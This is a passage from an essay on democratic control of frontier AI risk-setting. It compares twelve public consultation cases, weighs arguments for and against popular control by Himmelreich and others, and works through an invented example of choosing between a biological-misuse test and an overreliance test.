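| Case | Who could take part | Could they answer "do not build it" or "do not release it"? | What had to happen to the answers | Power over developers |
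|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's risk list, 2023–2026 | Companies, academics and security agencies | Nobody put the question | Nothing | None |
| Vote by 1,000 Americans, 2023 | A sample matched to the census | No, organisers removed that answer | OpenAI had to reply | None |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lot | Only by raising it themselves | Nothing | None |
| US institute's drafts and requests, 2024–2026 | Anyone who wrote in | Nobody put the question | At most, officials had to consider them | None |
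| US consultation on open weights, 2024 | Anyone who wrote in | Yes, for open weights | Officials advised the president | None |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | People and groups with relevant expertise | Nobody put the question | Drafters considered them and explained the main changes | Fines and limits on sales |
| Singapore's testing guide, 2025 | Anyone, though officials mainly wanted industry's views | Nobody put the question | Nothing | None |
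| China's 31 risks, 2023–2025 | An open comment period, with companies among the drafters | Nobody put the question | Nothing | Officials use the test to judge filings before launch |
| US release decisions, 2026 | Officials and companies | Nobody asked the public | Nothing | Export controls, used once |
| British parliamentary inquiries, 2025–2026 | Witnesses, and people who sent evidence | Only by raising it themselves | The government normally replies to the committee | None without a new law |
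| Mitochondrial donation, 2012–2015 | Survey and workshop participants, anyone who wrote in, then Parliament | Yes | Parliament had to vote on the regulations | Full control of clinics |
| US local votes on data centres, November 2026 | Local voters | Yes, for data centres | Most results were legally binding | Over sites, not models |

### Who sets the question and who answers it

Officials usually settled the main question before they invited comments. The US institute, Singapore and China all asked for comments on lists they had already written. The clearest exception is the data-centre votes, where residents wrote most of the questions. The EU is a partial exception, because it asked for views before drafting its list, although the AI Act had already defined systemic risk. The 1,000 Americans could add statements to their vote, but the Collective Intelligence Project wrote most of the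 list and decided which additions to keep.

Organisations probably respond to consultations more often than individuals, but the evidence is patchy. Private individuals sent only a small share of the submissions to the EU's first consultation, though they may have sent many of the comments on AI agents in the United States. US specialists mostly picked out organisations' comments, so organisations may get more attention even when they don't comment more often.

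The subject also affects who replies. Britain's open questionnaire on mitochondrial donation drew 1,836 responses, more than four times as many as the EU's consultation, though Britain has about a seventh of the EU's population. The British regulator asked whether to allow a medical treatment, while the AI Office asked how to classify systemic risks. Embryo research was already a familiar moral controversy, so plain wording alone would not have brought the AI Office as many replies.

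### The option of refusing

Officials or campaigners put the option of refusal to the public in only three of the twelve cases. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) describes the same gap in the design of AI systems, where people who take part often cannot reject the system itself. The paper argues that real control requires that option.

The three exceptions concerned one form of release, one medical treatment and particular sites. The Australian jury that could reject medical AI also had a narrow subject. No government in these cases asked its public whether a company should release a particular frontier model. Taiwan came closest to the wider question when participants in its online discussions voted on whether governments should slow AI down.

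### Legal force and public influence

Legal force and public influence do not reliably go together. The American export controls and the Chinese standard, neither of which the public controlled, had more direct effect on what companies could launch than anything the British or American public said about testing. Companies may have influenced voluntary documents such as Singapore's guide.

The data-centre votes gave the public both influence and legal force, but only over land, power and water. The EU code has legal weight and changed partly in response to civil society groups, although companies had better access to the drafters. Mitochondrial donation is harder to classify. Parliament made a binding decision after wide consultation, but most people who chose to answer the open questionnaires opposed the procedure. Whether the public got its way depends on whether those answers or the representative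 survey better reflected public opinion.

Legal force gives companies more reason to lobby, as the EU code showed, so a government that wants the public to benefit also has to change who can influence the list.

### The argument for popular control

The case for giving the public that power has four premises:

1. Frontier AI imposes serious risks on people who did not choose them.
2. Deciding which of those risks count most is partly a value judgement.
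3. People who make such judgements for others need authority from those affected.
4. A comment period does not give them that authority.

If all four premises are true, the public, or representatives it can remove, should decide which risks matter most. Neither a company nor a testing institute would have that authority, even if the institute held a comment period. Each premise is open to challenge.

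### Risks that people did not choose

Much of the evidence that the risks are serious is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated that if organisations carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

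These estimates may be too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. The categories overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but experts who rate each risk separately can give estimates they would reject if they saw them combined. A loss of $100 billion is also far more common than a million deaths, since one severe hurricane can cause it. Still, the danger would be serious even if the chances were a tenth as high as estimated.

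The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Many people choose to use AI, but it can also harm people who have never used it, for example if criminals use a model to steal their medical records.

However, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, points out that this division is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Compulsory standards, enforcement and liability protect passengers, and few people think passengers should vote on wing design. The first premise is therefore true, but on its own it supports stronger rules rather than more public participation.

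### Weighing one harm against another

Saeri and colleagues' scale shows why ranking risks involves values. Its top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates to $100,000 per death. The level called "substantial" ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty. The researchers were adapting existing frameworks, not putting a price on life. But they had to place deaths and money on the same scale, and they could not have found the right exchange rate by measurement.

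They acknowledge this problem. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their scale also leaves out harm to animals and AI systems, and because it covers only five years, it gives little weight to skills people might lose over a generation.

Much of the choice still depends on facts. If tests showed that no available model could help anyone make a biological weapon, that would be reason enough to move that risk down the list, without any philosophical argument. The second premise is only that the choice is *partly* a value judgement, which is hard to deny.

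The experts' five most severe risks included competition between developers and the concentration of power, which no test of a model can measure. The 1,000 Americans likewise ranked oversight and governance above every specific danger. If both groups are right, adding more tests would leave some of the most important problems unaddressed.

### Why experts need authority from others

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines who should choose the rules that AI systems follow. Reasonable people disagree about values and about how to settle them, so experts cannot prove to everyone else that the values they apply are correct. Steingrüber and Baum call the result a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democracy hope to fill with a fair political process.

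The same reasoning applies to a testing budget. A toxicologist knows more than a bus driver about nerve agents, but she can't use that knowledge to work out how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. If she decides for both of them, the bus driver can reasonably question her right to do so.

A majority vote does not fully answer that question either, because a majority can impose its values on a minority. For example, a national vote might well leave out police use of facial recognition, which worries Black people in Britain more than the public as a whole. Authority that comes from voting therefore needs limits, such as basic rights that a majority cannot remove.

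The third premise also leaves open how people should give their authority. Being able to vote a government out may be enough. This gives people less control than a right to vote on each question, but more than relying on a company's good intentions.

### What a comment period can do

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, point out that participants in open consultations have usually selected themselves, so their conclusions have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that if a developer can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use, participants depend on its goodwill, a problem that better recruitment would not fix. They compare this to living under a kind dictator, whose subjects have no guarantee that their good treatment will continue.

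As a remedy, they propose "participation teeth". The law would require an independent person or body to advise developers on whom to include and to check what the developers did with the answers. Participants could then challenge a developer that had misused or ignored their views.

One reasonable defence of comment periods is that they are not supposed to confer authority. When Congress authorizes an American agency to make a rule, the authority comes from Congress, and the comments help the agency avoid mistakes. But the US institute's guidelines on misuse have no such law behind them, and they leave the final judgement about acceptable risk to companies. The fourth premise is strongest in cases like that, where the public's only role is to comment.

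Together, the premises make a good case for democratic control over which categories of risk matter and how much risk is acceptable, but they do not show that voters should choose individual tests or approve each model.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand for wider participation rests on weak grounds, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions, use so many resources that it leads to injustices, create moral blind spots, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the demand.

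According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and can produce worse decisions. Coercion could justify it, as could a pervasive effect on people's lives or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI itself adds none of these. Software used in a court may be coercive, for example, but only because the court already is.

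Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts use it, and that this is a broader form of coercion. This stretches the meaning of "coercion". People cannot easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and democracies control it through laws and regulators without asking every customer to help design it. But the grid comparison also counts against leaving AI companies to set their own limits, because a technology people cannot avoid needs public rules, even if most people take no direct part in making them.

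The cost objection is strong against the consultations governments have actually held. The EU's drafting process, for example, favoured companies with staff to spare. More rounds of the same kind could worsen that imbalance.

The objection about cost is much weaker against a small group chosen by lot. Paying 100 people £150 a day for ten days would cost £150,000. Even if running the meetings cost another £1.5 million, the total would be about 0.3% of the £500 million the British government has announced for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

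Himmelreich is right that the public can overlook serious harms, as the facial recognition example suggests. But experts overlook harms too, and bias was removed from the UK institute's list without a public vote.

### What the public knows

A better-known objection is that most people know too little about AI. Supporters of democracy sometimes answer with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority vote among three people will be right 65% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98% of the time.

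When voters are more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that a majority vote is even less reliable than a single voter. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't if they all saw the same misleading video. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem requires a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can prove which values are correct. The theorem applies equally to a panel of experts, who may individually be more accurate than members of the public.

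Campaigners can influence what the public worries about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. It recommends that campaigners use everyday concerns to build demand for AI regulation. A public ranking of risks may therefore partly reflect which campaigners, who can include companies, had the best messages.

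In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann accepts that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and sometimes dismissive of experts, but considers control by company boards worse. She wants journalists and activists to help people understand the choices. Her comparison leaves out independent regulators, which are a more serious alternative to direct public control than company boards are. People need much less technical knowledge to decide which risks matter most than to design the tests.

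### Voters in one country, victims in another

A frontier model built in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in California. Some political theorists think everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while others would include only people who can be forced to obey it. The broader rule would require an American vote on releasing a model to include much of the world, while the narrower one would give a Kenyan hospital that suffers a cyberattack no claim to take part.

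This is the hardest objection to answer, because a national vote could make things worse for foreigners. American voters might accept a model whose profits stay in America while much of the danger falls elsewhere, and the company could then claim a democratic mandate. Existing institutions have the same weakness. Seger and colleagues concede that democratic laws and regulators can deal only with decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. They suggest choosing a representative group by lot from everyone affected, worldwide if necessary, but no institution could make a reluctant government obey the group.

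Still, the objection is no defence of the present arrangement. Kenyans have no vote on a company's board either.

### Whether elected institutions are enough

Himmelreich's claim that new forms of participation duplicate existing institutions is persuasive where those institutions work. It is less persuasive for Britain and the United States. Parliament could set limits on AI risk, but Britain has no general power to stop the release of a frontier model. The American government kept its framework for reviewing models secret from voters.

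Two recent works are more pessimistic. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought the American constitution had protected property so well that voters were powerless against owners. It concludes that modern democracies are not built to hold economic power to account, and so cannot meaningfully control AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that the technical, organisational and energy demands of large AI systems make democratic control of them an illusion.

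The data-centre votes are mixed evidence for Polanyi's argument. Residents of Trenton, Ohio, banned large data centres despite the money behind them, which the argument would not lead us to expect. The property company is now suing to protect its permits, which fits the argument. The argument about complexity is flawed because setting limits on a system is different from running it. Parliament, for example, decides which techniques fertility clinics may use, although it cannot culture an embryo itself. Zimmermann also warns that fatalism is self-fulfilling, because companies keep their power if the public assumes it can do nothing.

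In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich himself wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For AI testing, that could mean publishing the rules for reviewing models, answering comments in writing, or giving a testing institute a board with a lay majority. Most supporters of popular control would welcome all of these changes.

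### Access and token participation

Part of the dispute comes from the word "democratise". Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings: letting more people use AI, helping more people develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about how to govern it. These can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights lets more people use and adapt it, but if most people wanted the model kept private, the company has overruled them. Seger and colleagues give shared decisions priority because the public might reasonably choose to restrict access. More than a billion people now use AI, but using it has given them almost no say over what governments test it for.

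Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use public involvement to make a decision look fairer than it is. They distinguish three kinds of participation: unpaid work that improves AI systems, such as labelling images to pass a website's security check; short consultations; and long-term partnerships that aim at justice. They note that some cities require developers to hold public workshops before they can get a permit, but the experts who attend can then ignore residents' recommendations.

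That example suggests that a legal duty to consult would not be enough, because organisations can meet the duty and change nothing. Himmelreich might favour fewer consultations, while Sloane and colleagues want them designed for each setting, with more space for marginalised groups. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a set of "Democracy Levels", with milestones for judging how far an organisation has actually shared control of its decisions.

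### An example: one more test

Suppose a representative poll ranks overreliance on AI first among the public's concerns and biological misuse fifth. A government institute has several tests for biological misuse but none for overreliance. It has £2 million left, enough for one more test, and its staff plan to add another for biological misuse.

The figures in this example are invented. The staff estimate that another biological test would reduce the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, saving 10 lives on average. They think an overreliance test would lead developers to change their products and spare 2 million people a lasting loss of skill, such as the ability to check a medicine dose unaided. On these estimates, the biological test is better only if saving one life matters more than preserving such a skill for 200,000 people. More research could improve the estimates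 but could not settle that comparison.

Someone who wants experts to decide would probably choose the biological test. In Saeri and colleagues' study, weapons and cyberattacks had a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe under existing practices. With practical safeguards the chance was still above 10%, compared with between 5% and 10% for overreliance. But these figures don't measure how much one more test would reduce each danger, and a first test for overreliance might teach the institute more than another one for biological misuse.

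Although a strict supporter of popular control would tell the institute to follow the poll and test for overreliance, the institute would do better to put the choice between the two tests to the public. Poll respondents said what worried them most, not which test to add. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes recent work arguing that democratic control of AI involves more than adding up people's feedback. If people still chose overreliance when given the choice between tests, a supporter of popular control would expect the institute to accept that.

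Himmelreich's approach would leave the decision with the institute but make the institute more accountable. Ministers could publish the criteria for choosing tests, and Parliament could question the institute about its reasons. If the criteria favoured the most severe harms, as the UK institute's do, the institute would probably choose the biological test. Sloane and colleagues' approach would start earlier. Teachers, patients and others who have seen overreliance would help the institute decide what a test should measure.

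Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts and the public could divide the work. In this example, a group chosen by lot could decide how to weigh lives against skills, using the staff's estimates without seeing the secret details behind them. The staff could add a danger the group had missed.

This is the best option when the choice can wait a few months. If the staff have evidence that a new model is about to make a biological attack much easier, they should run the biological test immediately and explain why afterwards. Otherwise the group's choice should stand unless the staff can show that it relied on a factual mistake.
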